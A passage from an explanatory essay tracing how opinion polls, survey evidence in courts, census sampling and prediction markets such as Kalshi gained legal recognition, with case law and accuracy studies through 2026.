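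Consumer scores took 13 years to gain legal recognition and 31 to gain official reliance. Counting from Durand's study would make the lags 36 and 54 years, but Durand had shown only that a few facts helped to separate good loans from bad, and nobody was yet selling a score. "Recognition" is a slightly odd word for a method that was never illegal. "Official reliance" is also a loose description of what happened in 1995, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were not government departments, although the whole mortgage market treated their instructions almost as law.

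The clearest reversal happened in Australia, where Dun had a legal privilege for two years before the Privy Council took it away.

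## Opinion polls and sample surveys

An opinion poll uses a small sample to estimate the views of a large population. The first national polls of this kind appeared in the United States in 1935. No law prohibited them, so pollsters mainly had to convince people that a small sample could represent the whole country. They convinced newspapers and government agencies within a few years and judges within a few decades, but American law still does not allow sampling to be used for dividing seats in the House of Representatives.

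### Why a small sample can be enough

In a simple random sample, chance alone decides whom the pollster asks, and everyone in the population has the same chance of selection. If a share *p* of a sample of *n* people gives a certain answer, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

In about 95 samples out of 100, the sample's share will be within the margin of error of the population's true share. For a sample of 1,000 people who divide evenly between two candidates, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points.

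The formula for the margin of error does not include the size of the population. As long as the sample is a small part of the population, 1,000 people give about the same margin of error for the United States as for Ohio. Quadrupling the sample only halves the margin.

But the formula covers only the error that comes from chance in drawing the sample. It assumes that the people who answer resemble those who don't. If people choose for themselves whether to take part, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate for the kind of people who volunteer, but doesn't make them more representative of the population.

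### Two million ballots against fifty thousand

American newspapers had run informal "straw polls" since 1824, and also reported election betting odds. The *Literary Digest*, a weekly magazine, ran the best known straw poll and had picked the winner of every presidential election from 1916 to 1932. In 1936 it mailed about 10 million ballots, mostly to people listed in telephone directories and car registers, and got back nearly 2.4 million. It printed the final count on 31 October under the heading *Landon, 1,293,669; Roosevelt, 972,897* (1936). Based on that count, Alf Landon, the Republican, looked likely to defeat President Franklin Roosevelt easily.

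George Gallup, a market researcher at an advertising agency, published his first opinion poll in October 1935, according to American University. In 1936 he forecast a Roosevelt victory from a sample of about 50,000, a figure given in DePaul University's *Forecasting the 1936 Presidential Election*.

| | Sample | Roosevelt's share | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Literary Digest* | 2.27 million | 42.9% | 19.6 points |
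| Gallup | About 50,000 | 55.7% | 6.8 points |
| Election | | 62.5% | |

If the Digest's ballots had come from a random sample, the margin of error would have been less than a tenth of a percentage point. A random sample of just 25 voters would have come closer to the actual result than the Digest did about 19 times in 20.

The 1936 Literary Digest poll failed mainly because Landon's supporters were more likely to reply, though its mailing list was also somewhat too Republican. The usual explanation, which Gallup promoted for the rest of his career, is that people with telephones and cars were rich and voted Republican. Lusinchi (2012), in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, tested this with a Gallup survey from May 1937 that asked people whether they had received a Digest ballot and whether they had sent it back. He estimates that about 54 percent of car and telephone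 owners voted for Roosevelt.

His estimates imply that a typical 1,000 people on the mailing list included 566 Roosevelt supporters and 434 Landon supporters. About 18 percent of the Roosevelt supporters (102 people) and about 31 percent of the Landon supporters (136 people) returned their ballots. Roosevelt therefore received 102 of the 238 returned ballots, or 43 percent, although most people on the list preferred him. By these estimates, the list caused 5.9 points of the error and the difference in response rates caused 13.7.

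The exact split of the error between the list and the replies is uncertain. In the 1937 survey, 64 percent of people who remembered getting a ballot claimed to have returned it, when the real figure was 24 percent, and Lusinchi had to correct for this with some guesswork. Peverill Squire's earlier analysis of the same survey attributed 11 points to the list and 7 to the replies. Lusinchi and Squire agree that the Digest would have picked the right winner if everyone had answered.

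The *Literary Digest*'s editors had enough information to suspect a problem with their 1936 poll. Their ballots asked how people had voted in 1932, and Runestone Academy, an online statistics textbook, calculates that 51 percent of those who replied recalled voting Republican, whereas only 40 percent of voters had actually done so. In 1932 the magazine had warned that in two states its ballots "somehow failed to come back in adequate quantity" from Democrats, and had overruled its own figures there. It saw the same pattern in the same states in 1936 but decided to trust the count, and it closed two years later.

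Gallup's forecast was much better but still poor. A random sample of 50,000 people would have had a margin of error of 0.4 points, and he missed by 6.8. He had used quotas, so each interviewer had to find set numbers of men, women, young people and poor people but could choose the individuals. Because he named the right winner and the Digest didn't, few people asked why he was so far off.

### Newspapers, clients and Congress

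By 1940 Gallup's reports appeared in 106 newspapers and reached an estimated 8 million people. Newspaper fees did not cover the cost, so market research for companies subsidised the public polls. Gallup and his rival Elmo Roper both thought election forecasts had little social value. *A Gold Mine and a Tool for Democracy* (Igo 2006) explains that they kept forecasting because companies could not easily check the results of a survey about toothpaste, so they judged a pollster by how well he predicted elections.

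Elections gave polling a regular public test that a credit agency or a life insurer never had, but they tested only part of what pollsters sold. Polls on public policy used smaller samples and got less checking, since no vote would show that they were wrong. Gallup designed his samples to resemble the people he expected to vote, but he presented the results as the voice of the people. In 21 of his surveys from 1936 and 1937, women made up 34 percent of the sample and black people 1.9 percent, although about a tenth of Americans were black.

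Some members of Congress disliked the polls from the beginning. Walter Pierce, a Democrat from Oregon, wanted to regulate them because he thought voters would join whichever side seemed to be winning. Other critics said that the public knew too little for its opinions to guide lawmakers. The American Historical Association's *Are Opinion Polls Useful?* (1946), a pamphlet for soldiers, conceded that a third of the nation had only a vague idea of what a tariff was, but argued that polls could at least show Congress how well informed people were.

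Suspicion that Gallup's polls were politically biased led to a formal inquiry after the 1944 election. Gallup had again underestimated Roosevelt's vote, partly because he expected a low turnout and had lowered Roosevelt's figures in some states. On 28 December he testified before the House Special Committee to Investigate Campaign Expenditures (1944). The committee's technical advisers found several defects in his methods but concluded that scientific sampling, "carefully and rigidly used", gave dependable results quickly and cheaply. They also called it an important contribution to democracy.

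### The failure of 1948

The advisers' warning about methods had little effect until 1948, when every major pollster predicted that Thomas Dewey would defeat President Harry Truman. The percentages below come from Random Services' *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls*.

| | Truman | Dewey | Other candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archibald Crossley's forecast | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| Gallup's forecast | 44 | 50 | 6 |
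| Roper's forecast | 38 | 53 | 9 |
| Result | 50 | 45 | 5 |

Walt Disney's company cancelled its contract with Gallup, and a survey of 1,100 business executives found that most were shocked. Eight days after the election, the Social Science Research Council, an academic body, appointed a committee to investigate. It wanted to move quickly because it feared the controversy would damage all of social science while Congress was deciding whether a new national science foundation should fund the field.

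That gave the committee a motive to be gentle, but its 1949 report was severe. It found that pollsters had stopped interviewing too early to catch late changes of mind, and had assumed that undecided voters would split the same way as decided ones. It also criticised quota sampling and poor interviewing. It identified eight steps in forecasting that could each introduce errors, and saw no reason to think errors as large as those of 1948 were unlikely in future.

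The problem with quotas predated 1948. Interviewers were mostly middle class and avoided the poorest homes, and an experiment in 1942 found that working people gave different answers to white-collar and working-class interviewers. The American Presidency Project's *Real Clear Politics Average Accuracy Record* compares Gallup's estimates with shares of all votes cast. He underestimated the Democrat in every presidential election from 1936 to 1948, by 5.1, 2.7, 1.9 and 5.0 points. Chance alone would rarely produce four misses in the same direction, and certainly not four of that size. The 1948 election was the first one close enough for the error to make Gallup predict the wrong winner.

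In 1949 pollsters began testing probability sampling, in which a fixed procedure decides whom to interview and gives everyone a known chance of selection. This method was much harder to carry out. Elizabeth Wagner, one of Roper's interviewers in New York, reported locked front doors, residents who were never at home, and doormen who threw her out "like a Third Avenue drunk". In Harlem, where many buildings had no doorbells or lists of tenants, counting the homes on one side of a block took most of an afternoon. In the following years pollsters gradually gave interviewers less freedom to choose whom to interview and kept polling until closer to election day.

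Gallup's average error on the winner's share fell from 3.7 points in the four elections up to 1948 to 2.2 points in the sixteen from 1952 to 2012, calculated from the American Presidency Project's figures. Academic critics had described most of the defects years earlier, but pollsters made serious changes only when their clients noticed them.

### From hearsay to evidence

Trademark cases often depend on what the public believes. If a company sells clocks under a name that buyers associate with another firm, the plaintiff has to prove the association. Plaintiffs traditionally did this by calling 20 or 30 witnesses they had chosen from different parts of the country.

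The Elgin National Watch Company sued the Elgin Clock Company, which made clocks for cars. As evidence, it offered about 2,000 replies to questions that an advertising firm had mailed to jewellers across the United States. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, in *Elgin Nat. Watch Co. v. Elgin Clock Co.* (1928), refused them as hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts, and courts usually exclude it because the other side cannot question the speaker. The judge acknowledged that it was hard in practice to prove what a name meant nationwide, but held that an expert could not base an opinion on the unsworn answers of absent jewellers.

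Elgin's survey was weak. It relied on voluntary replies by post, as the Digest did, and it asked jewellers to guess what their customers thought. But the judge excluded it for a different reason, under a rule that would have kept out even a perfect survey.

Companies looked for ways round the rule. In a case that reached an appeals court in 1958, one company had 45 of its survey respondents testify, which largely defeated the purpose of sampling. *Public Opinion Polls and Surveys as Evidence* (Becker, 1991) describes a dissenting judge in 1948 who asked women himself whether they would connect "Miss 17" girdles with the magazine *Seventeen*. In 1951 a federal appeals court admitted a survey about an orange drink because it showed only how people reacted to the drink, not what was in the bottle. But two years later, Florida's highest court upheld the exclusion of a Roper poll. A black man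 accused of raping a white woman had offered it to show that he could not get a fair trial in the county. The court called the poll "hearsay based upon hearsay", because neither the interviewers nor the people they had questioned testified.

In 1960 a handbook for federal judges on long and complex trials recommended standards for surveys. Three years later, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York relied on the handbook in *Zippo Manufacturing Company v. Rogers Imports, Inc.* (1963), the decision that Becker considers the turning point. Zippo accused Rogers of selling copies of its cigarette lighters. Zippo's experts ran three surveys, each with a probability sample of about 500 smokers. In one, 34.7 percent of the smokers shown a Rogers lighter thought it was a Zippo. The formula gives a margin of error of about 4 points, but the true margin was probably somewhat wider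 because the interviewers visited clusters of neighbouring homes.

The judge gave two reasons for admitting the surveys even if they were hearsay. First, courts already accepted statements about a person's present state of mind, such as "I think this is a Zippo." Second, he thought the surveys were necessary and trustworthy. Nobody could bring 115 million smokers to court, and eighty hand-picked witnesses would be a worse guide to what they believed. The people interviewed did not have to rely on memory and had no reason to lie. Rogers objected that interviewers had not shown them its display card, which carried the Rogers name. The judge replied that this reduced the weight of the survey but did not make it inadmissible.

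Under this approach, judges had to examine how a survey was done. They now ask whether it covered the right population, whether the sample was representative, whether experts ran it, and whether the interviewers knew its purpose. One appeals court threw out a survey of 15 union members who were already known to dislike their leaders. But acceptance was uneven. In 1985 an Indiana court still described the admissibility of polls as a new question in that state. Federal judges can now consult Diamond, Kugler and Druckman's *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (2025), a chapter in the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025).

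### Sampling in the census

In 1937 the US government asked unemployed people to register by post and, like the Digest, missed many who did not reply. About 7.8 million registered. Government statisticians also sent postal workers to every home on a random 2 percent of mail routes. This small sample included people who had not registered, and from it the statisticians estimated that about 11 million people were unemployed.

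The Census Bureau adopted sampling in 1940, when it asked only one person in twenty some of its questions. During the war it used samples for surveys between censuses. A wartime newspaper column reproduced in *America at war! (1941–)* describes how the Bureau picked 68 areas of the country for a survey of what consumers needed.

In 1957 Congress expressly authorised the bureau to use sampling, except in the population count used to divide House seats among the states. The exception became important after the 1990 census, which undercounted the population by about four million and missed black and Hispanic people at higher rates than white people. For 2000 the bureau planned to visit only a sample of the households that did not return their forms, then use a separate survey of 750,000 households to estimate how many people it had missed. In *Department of Commerce v. United States House of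 Representatives* (1999), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the census statute prohibited both uses of sampling for dividing House seats. It did not decide whether the Constitution, which calls for an "actual Enumeration", also prohibited them.

The case for sampling was that door-to-door counting makes systematic errors of its own, which a good survey can measure. Justice Antonin Scalia gave the best argument against sampling in a separate opinion. He accepted that a traditional count might not be the most accurate method, but thought it left less room for partisan manipulation. An official who wants more seats for one party can change the result more easily by choosing among statistical models than by working from a list of names. This fear is reasonable, although fixing the method in advance could also address it. The Court also treats sampling differently from statistical guesswork.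 In 2002 it let the bureau fill in missing households by copying data from their neighbours, which moved a seat from Utah to North Carolina.

### Bans before elections

Some democracies restrict polls because they fear the effect on voters. Italy bans publication in the last two weeks of a campaign, and Spain in the last five days. In 2002 France shortened its ban from a week to the day before the vote and the day itself.

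In 1993, Canada banned the publication of new polls during the last three days of federal campaigns. The government argued that a false poll published at the last minute could mislead voters before anyone had time to expose it. In *Thomson Newspapers Co. v. Canada* (1998), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the ban by five votes to three as an unjustified limit on free expression. The majority saw little evidence that polls had misled Canadians, and pointed out that the ban suppressed good polls along with bad ones. The dissenters considered three days a minor restriction, justified by the time it gave critics to respond. Parliament then required anyone who first publishes an election poll to say who paid for it, how many people took part and what the margin of error was, and limited the ban on new polls to election day.

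The disclosure rule deals with the government's concern more directly, since readers can judge a poll only if they know how it was done. A ban also leaves parties free to commission private polls, so only voters go without the information.

### How far the public trusts polls

In 1944 many Americans had never heard of opinion polls, according to Eric Goldman's *Poll on the Polls*, an early survey on the subject. By the late 1950s polling was an ordinary part of politics. Candidates regularly bought private polls, and pollsters earned about $1 million from them in the 1956 and 1958 campaigns. A 2011 review of surveys about surveys, by Jibum Kim and colleagues, found that Americans' attitudes toward them became more negative between the mid-1990s and the 2000s. In a 2017 Marist poll, about six in ten voters had little or no trust in polls. The true share may be higher, because people who distrust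 polls are less likely to answer one.

Public trust in polls has not closely followed their accuracy. The final national average in 2016 had Hillary Clinton ahead by 3.2 points, and she won the popular vote by 2.1. But several state polls were badly wrong, and one news site had put her chance of winning at 98.2 percent, so many people remember the year as a polling disaster. The national polls were less accurate in 2020, when their error was the largest in forty years. In 2024 the final average was within 1.3 points for both candidates but again underestimated Donald Trump's support.

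Falling response rates are the oldest of the current threats. Pew Research Center got answers from 36 percent of the households in its telephone polls in 1997 and from 6 percent in 2018, a quarter of the Digest's rate. Polls with low response rates can still work because pollsters now weight the answers, counting a person from an underrepresented group more heavily. Weighting the Digest's ballots by past vote would have put Roosevelt ahead, though with a large error. Weighting fails when the people who answer differ from others of the same age, education and past vote, which is a likely reason the polls misjudged Trump's support.

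Many firms have moved to cheap online panels that anyone can join, and some members answer carelessly or dishonestly for the payment. When Pew tested one such panel in 2022, 12 percent of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. AI has made deliberate fraud easier. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that answered online surveys and passed 99.8 percent of the checks meant to catch inattentive people and bots. He calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 election. Those polls were nearly tied, and he did not show that anyone had faked responses to them. Panels that recruit members by writing to random addresses are better protected but cost more.

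Gallup stopped asking about voting intentions starting with the 2016 election, and in 2026 it stopped publishing presidential approval ratings after more than eighty years.

### The five dates

| | Published polls, United States | Surveys as court evidence, United States | Census Bureau sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation | 1935 | 1928, *Elgin*, though the court refused the survey | 1940 |
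| Demonstrated usefulness | 1936 | 1936, from election polls (1949 is an alternative) | 1937, the unemployment check |
| Legal recognition | Never illegal | 1963, *Zippo* | 1957, except for House seats |
| Official reliance | About 1942, wartime agencies | 1963, *Zippo* | 1940 |
| Social acceptance | About 1960, weaker since the 1990s | About 1990, among judges | About 1960, among users of statistics |

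Officials began to rely on published polls about six years after they first appeared. Roosevelt was an early enthusiast, and Roper advised several agencies on public opinion during the Second World War, though the government often used polls to plan its publicity rather than to decide policy. In Canada, the right to publish polls up to the day before an election dates from 1998.

The lag for court evidence is 27 years if counted from 1936 to *Zippo*, or 24 if it ends with the handbook. Both figures may overstate how slow the judges were, because Gallup's success in 1936 came from a flawed method, and the *Zippo* surveys used probability sampling, which commercial pollsters began to test only in 1949. Counting from 1949 gives a lag of 14 years. *Elgin* came before the lag began, since in 1928 nobody had yet shown that such surveys worked.

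Officials began to rely on the Census Bureau's sampling 3 years after the unemployment check, and it gained legal recognition after 20 years. Sampling is still illegal for dividing House seats, 89 years after the check.

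## Event contracts and prediction markets

An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens, and nothing if it doesn't. People trade these contracts on exchanges called prediction markets, whose prices serve as forecasts of elections, interest rates, football games and much else. The markets compete with opinion polls but have had far more legal trouble, because an event contract almost perfectly fits Mr Justice Hawkins's definition of a wager.

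### Reading a price as a probability

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a governor wins re-election, and it trades at 62 cents. Ana thinks the governor has a 70 percent chance, so she buys 100 contracts for $62. Ben takes the other side by paying the remaining 38 cents on each, and the exchange holds the whole $100 until the election. If the governor wins, Ana collects the $100 and makes $38. If he loses, Ben collects it and Ana loses $62. By her own estimate, her expected profit is

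(0.70 × $38) − (0.30 × $62) = $8.

If the true chance were 62 percent, her expected profit would be zero. Traders therefore have a reason to buy when they think the event is likelier than the price implies, and to sell when they think it is less likely. Ana can also sell before the election. If a good debate moves the price to 75 cents, she can sell for $75 and make a profit of $13.

A price of 62 cents only approximates a 62 percent chance, though people usually read it that way. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, the economist Charles Manski (2006) imagined traders who each stake the same amount and care only about expected profit. At 62 cents, a dollar covers 1 ÷ 0.62 contracts for a buyer and 1 ÷ 0.38 for a seller, so the two sides match only if 62 percent of the traders are buyers. We can then infer that 62 percent of them put the chance above 62 percent, but not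 how far above. At the extremes, the average belief could be as low as about 38 percent (0.62 × 0.62), if the buyers are all barely above 62 percent and the sellers all think the governor has no chance, or as high as about 86 percent (0.62 + 0.38 × 0.62), if the buyers are all certain he will win and the sellers are all just below 62 percent. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz showed in the same year that under more ordinary assumptions about risk, the price is close to the average belief.

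Very low prices are less reliable. Suppose an event a year away has a 1 percent chance of happening, but its contract trades at 3 cents. A trader who bets against it must put up 97 cents for an expected gain of 2 cents. That is a return of about 2 percent, when a savings account might pay 4 percent. Unless the exchange pays interest on stakes, traders have little reason to correct the price, and it can stay at three times what it should be.

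### Election betting before the polls

Americans bet heavily on presidential elections long before anyone designed a market to produce forecasts. *Historical Presidential Betting Markets* (Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf, 2004) describes organised betting in New York's financial district from 1868 to 1940. Betting commissioners held the stakes and typically kept 5 percent of the winnings, and newspapers printed the odds almost daily during campaigns. In 1916 people bet about $165 million in 2002 dollars.

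In the fifteen elections from 1884 to 1940, the betting favourite in mid-October won eleven times and lost once, in 1916. The odds in the other three were about even. That is a good record for a time with almost no scientific polling, although several of the elections were landslides that a careful newspaper reader could also have predicted.

Election betting was often illegal, but brokers handled bets openly, and the police mostly left them alone. Rhode and Strumpf attribute its decline partly to Gallup and his rivals, whose polls gave newspapers more respectable numbers to print, and partly to New York's legalisation of betting on horse races in 1939.

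Polls may also have largely replaced betting markets as a way to forecast elections. Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien (2012), in *Markets vs. Polls as Election Predictors*, found that betting prices before the polling era predicted elections almost as well as polls did later, but that once polls existed, prices added no predictive information beyond them.

### Iowa's exemption

Three economists at the University of Iowa opened a small market on the 1988 presidential election, in which people traded with their own money. It grew into the Iowa Electronic Markets. In February 1992 the staff of the CFTC, the federal futures regulator, sent the university a no-action letter, a promise not to recommend enforcement against a particular activity. A second letter in June 1993 covered a wider range of markets. The conditions were that the university run the markets for teaching and research and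 make no profit from them, and that nobody invest more than $500.

A no-action letter doesn't declare an activity lawful, and the staff can withdraw it. Iowa had permission to run an experiment, but a company that wanted to run the same market as a business had no similar way to get permission. Hanson complained about this gap when he wrote that such markets were only allowed by accident.

### The market that lasted a day in public

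In 2003 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, planned a Policy Analysis Market where traders would forecast political and military developments in the Middle East. On 28 July two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, attacked it as a federal betting parlour on terrorism. Its website had shown sample contracts on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. The Pentagon cancelled the project the next day, before anyone had traded.

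The senators objected that an attacker could profit from his own attack, or trade to mislead people watching the price. Small stakes limit the first danger, because a few hundred dollars is little incentive to organise an assassination. The second is harder to dismiss, although a trader who pushes the price the wrong way gives others a chance to profit by correcting it. The senators also objected that the government should not let people make money from deaths. This resembles the old complaint against life insurance, and evidence about the market's accuracy could not have answered it.

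Hanson, who had helped to design the market, later rated the press coverage and found that better-informed articles were more favorable to the project. This is weak evidence because he was judging articles about his own work, but it is consistent with how quickly the project was cancelled. The Pentagon had no results to defend the market with, much as the Equitable had none in 1761.

### Congress writes a rule for events

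In 2000, Congress extended commodities law to contracts on events that had economic consequences and that the parties could not control. The more important change came in 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law passed in response to the financial crisis, put swaps under the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction. A swap is usually a private contract between financial firms to exchange payments, but the Act's definition also covers contracts whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Ordinary people may trade swaps only on a federally approved exchange.

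The Act also has a "special rule" that lets the CFTC prohibit an event contract involving unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or similar activity if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest. In 2011 the agency's Regulation 40.11 banned contracts in those categories outright. However, exchanges could certify for themselves that a new contract followed the rules and start trading it on the next business day. The agency would then have to decide whether to stop it.

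In the same Act, Congress banned futures on film box-office receipts, which the CFTC had just approved. Hollywood studios had opposed them. American law still prohibits futures by name on only two things, onions and box-office receipts.

In April 2012, the CFTC refused a request from the North American Derivatives Exchange to list contracts on that year's elections. It classed the contracts as gaming and thought they might harm the integrity of elections. It also found that nobody could reasonably use them for hedging, because the economic effects of an election were too hard to predict. The usefulness of the contracts' forecasts to everyone else did not change the decision.

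PredictIt, an American site run with Victoria University of Wellington, got a no-action letter from the staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) in 2014. The letter allowed it to accept up to $850 per person on each contract and up to 5,000 traders per question. CFTC staff withdrew the letter eight years later, in 2022, and told the site to close by the following February. Traders sued, and in 2023 a federal appeals court stopped the agency from shutting the site down, so it kept operating.

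### Kalshi wins on elections

Kalshi took the harder route of becoming a fully regulated exchange. The CFTC approved it in 2020 after a nine-month review, according to the Third Circuit's *KalshiEX, LLC v. Flaherty* (2026), a federal appeals court decision discussed below. In 2023 Kalshi tried to list contracts on which party would control each house of Congress. The agency prohibited the contracts under the special rule, and Kalshi sued.

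In September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb of the federal district court in Washington ruled for Kalshi. The CFTC had argued that trading election contracts amounted to gaming, and that many states outlawed betting on elections. Cobb held that the special rule applies to the event underlying a contract, not to the act of trading it. A contract on a football game might involve gaming, but an election is neither a game nor unlawful. She therefore did not need to decide whether the contracts were good for the public. An appeals court refused to delay her ruling, and trading resumed in October, a month before the presidential election. The CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025.

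Kalshi won its case by persuading a judge that elections fell outside a list of suspect categories. It did not have to show that its forecasts were good.

### How accurate are the prices?

Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz made the best-known comparison of prediction markets and polls in *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (2008). They used an Iowa contract that paid according to a candidate's share of the vote, so a price of 52 cents was a forecast of 52 percent. They compared 964 national polls from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with the market price at the time of each poll. The market was closer to the eventual result 74 percent of the time. Its advantage was significant in all five elections for forecasts made more than 100 days ahead.

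Erikson and Wlezien objected in the same year that this comparison was unfair to polls. A poll in June measures how people would vote in June, and early leads usually shrink. If a candidate leads by 20 points in June and such leads have typically halved by November, the poll supports a forecast of a 10-point lead. Polls they adjusted in this way did better than the Iowa market. David Rothschild (2009) corrected both polls and market prices for their known biases in the 2008 election. He found that the market did better early in the campaign and in the races that were hardest to call.

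Erikson and Wlezien are right that an expert can learn more from a poll than its headline figure. But a newspaper reader in 2004 could see only the headline figure and the market price, and the price was usually closer to the result. The 964 polls also came from only five elections, and polls in the same campaign can all be wrong for the same reason, so they provide much less evidence than their number suggests.

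Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang (2025) later studied far more contracts, covering over 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. They counted a market as correct if its price favoured the outcome that occurred. On this measure PredictIt was right in 93 percent of its markets, Kalshi in 78 percent and Polymarket, a much larger exchange that trades in cryptocurrency, in 67 percent. The exchanges offered contracts on different questions, so these percentages do not rank them fairly. Prices for the same event also often differed between exchanges, and the gaps were widest in the final two weeks. This result is more damaging, because if large sums of money reliably corrected mistakes, traders should have closed those gaps by buying where the price was lower and selling where it was higher.

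In *Makers and Takers* (2025), Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan studied more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts. The prices were informative and became more accurate as the event approached. But people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60 percent of their money on average, so a 5-cent contract paid out much less than 5 percent of the time. This bias is worst for unlikely events, including the disasters that a government might most want to forecast.

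Kalshi's record on economic data is more favorable. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, a paper by the economists Anthony Diercks, Jared Dean Katz and Jonathan Wright (2026) published by the Federal Reserve, compared Kalshi's prices with professional forecasts. Kalshi's forecasts of headline inflation were better than those from the usual survey of economists, and its forecasts of unemployment were about as good. They also changed by the minute and gave a probability for each possible outcome, which most surveys do not. This evidence is promising, but it covers only a few years of monthly figures.

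### Sports, and four appeals courts

In 2024 Kalshi's lawyers told a federal appeals court that Congress had not wanted sports betting on derivatives markets. In January 2025 Kalshi began offering contracts on sports, a month after a competitor did. It later sold contracts on point spreads and combinations of results, and advertised itself as "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states". According to the Ninth Circuit in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026), sports made up over 90 percent of Kalshi's trades in 2025 and 95 percent of its revenue.

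States license sportsbooks, tax them and set a minimum age for their customers. Several told Kalshi to stop, and Kalshi went to court to block them, arguing that only the CFTC could regulate a federal exchange. The resulting appeals concern temporary orders, so the judges were assessing who was likely to win. They had to decide whether a sports contract is a swap and whether federal law displaces state gambling law for swaps on an approved exchange.

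| Appeals court, 2026 | Is a sports contract a swap? | Does federal law displace state gambling law for swaps on an approved exchange? | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit, April | Yes | Yes, by implication | Kalshi |
| Ninth Circuit, August | No | Yes, expressly | Nevada |
| Sixth Circuit, September | No | No | Ohio and Tennessee |

The Third Circuit read the definition of a swap literally, as requiring only that an event have economic consequences. A game's result has them for sponsors, advertisers, television networks and the teams. The court then considered which activity Congress had taken over. New Jersey described the activity as gambling, which states have long controlled, but the majority described it as trading on federal exchanges. Congress put that trading under one regulator in 1974 to end a patchwork of state rules, and the majority reasoned that a state ban would recreate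 the patchwork.

The dissenting judge agreed that a plain reading covered sports contracts but thought the majority's reading covered far too much. *A Swap By Any Other Name* recounts the judge's example of a bet on a neighbourhood ping-pong match, which also has a financial consequence because one of the bettors gains money. Trading swaps off an exchange is illegal, so under the majority's reading anyone who made such a bet would be committing a felony. The majority answered that Congress let regulators refine the definition, so they could exclude such cases. That answer is workable, but it means every licensed sportsbook in the country had been depending on regulators not to enforce the rule against it.

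The Ninth Circuit started from the ordinary meaning of "event." People call the Super Bowl an event, but they would usually call a seven-point win by one team an outcome. The court also doubted that Congress had overturned decades of gambling law through a broad definition in a statute about Wall Street. It wrote that "Kalshi has a gambling problem" and compared a customer who bets at Caesars Sportsbook that the Las Vegas Raiders will win by more than 7.5 points with one who buys a contract on the same result from Kalshi. The payoffs work in the same way.

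The argument about the word "event" is weaker than the one about context. If a team's victory is an outcome rather than an event, so is a candidate's, and it is hard to see how election contracts would be swaps either. The court avoided the problem by sending Nevada's challenge to Kalshi's election contracts back to the lower court.

On the second question, the Ninth Circuit mostly agreed with Kalshi. It read the CFTC's "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps on approved exchanges as excluding the states. Nevada won only because the contracts were not swaps, and because Regulation 40.11 banned gaming contracts in any case. One of the three judges, Kenneth Lee, doubted that the statute itself banned all gaming contracts, but saw no need to decide that while the regulation was in force.

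The Sixth Circuit gave the states a broader victory. *Sixth Circuit Rules 3-0 That Ohio and Tennessee Can Enforce Gambling Law* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the judges found the contracts were not swaps and held that federal law would not protect them even if they were. In November the Fourth Circuit ruled 2-1 for Maryland. *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the two judges in the majority wrote separate opinions on different grounds, while the dissenter thought the contracts were swaps.

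### The regulator changes the rules

Under the Trump administration, the CFTC has taken Kalshi's side. In October 2026 it issued one rule and proposed another. *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026) describes the issued rule as an exemption for state-licensed sportsbooks, which addresses the ping-pong problem where it mattered most. The proposed rule would write event contracts into the definition of a swap. It covers contracts on sports, politics and culture, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*.

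On 4 December the agency also approved a final rule amending Regulation 40.11, as Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reported. Three days later, Kalshi told the Supreme Court that the new rule rescinded and replaced the regulation the Ninth Circuit had relied on.

These rules matter much more in the Ninth Circuit than in the Sixth. The Ninth Circuit has already accepted that states cannot regulate true swaps on a federal exchange, so if the CFTC can lawfully define sports contracts as swaps, both of the court's main reasons for siding with Nevada weaken. The Sixth Circuit's ruling would survive a new definition because it rejected federal protection even for swaps. States will also argue that an agency's power to refine a definition does not allow it to legalise sports betting nationwide, and the Ninth Circuit's remarks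 about Congress suggest that some judges would agree.

The Supreme Court had not agreed to hear the dispute by early December. New Jersey asked it to review the Third Circuit's decision, with support from 39 states, the District of Columbia, a Native American tribe and the National Football League (Tupikova 2026, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*). Crypto.com, whose exchange is the same North American Derivatives Exchange that the CFTC turned down in 2012, asked the Court to review its loss in Nevada. Nevada also wants the Court to review that case, even though it won.

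Kalshi asked the Supreme Court to wait, according to *Kalshi Doesn’t Want SCOTUS To Take Case Yet, But Nevada Does* (Gouker, 2026). It wants the justices to reject New Jersey's petition, cancel the Sixth and Ninth Circuit rulings against it, and have those courts reconsider in light of the new rules. Kalshi would then keep its one appeals court victory without those two defeats.

Some states have gone beyond civil cases. Minnesota enacted a criminal ban on prediction markets. According to Vladeck, Utah charged Kalshi and its founders with felonies a day after the CFTC sued to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws. Gouker reports that Utah dropped the charges after Kalshi, despite its federal licence, stopped offering sports contracts and some others there.

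### Why prediction markets stayed small

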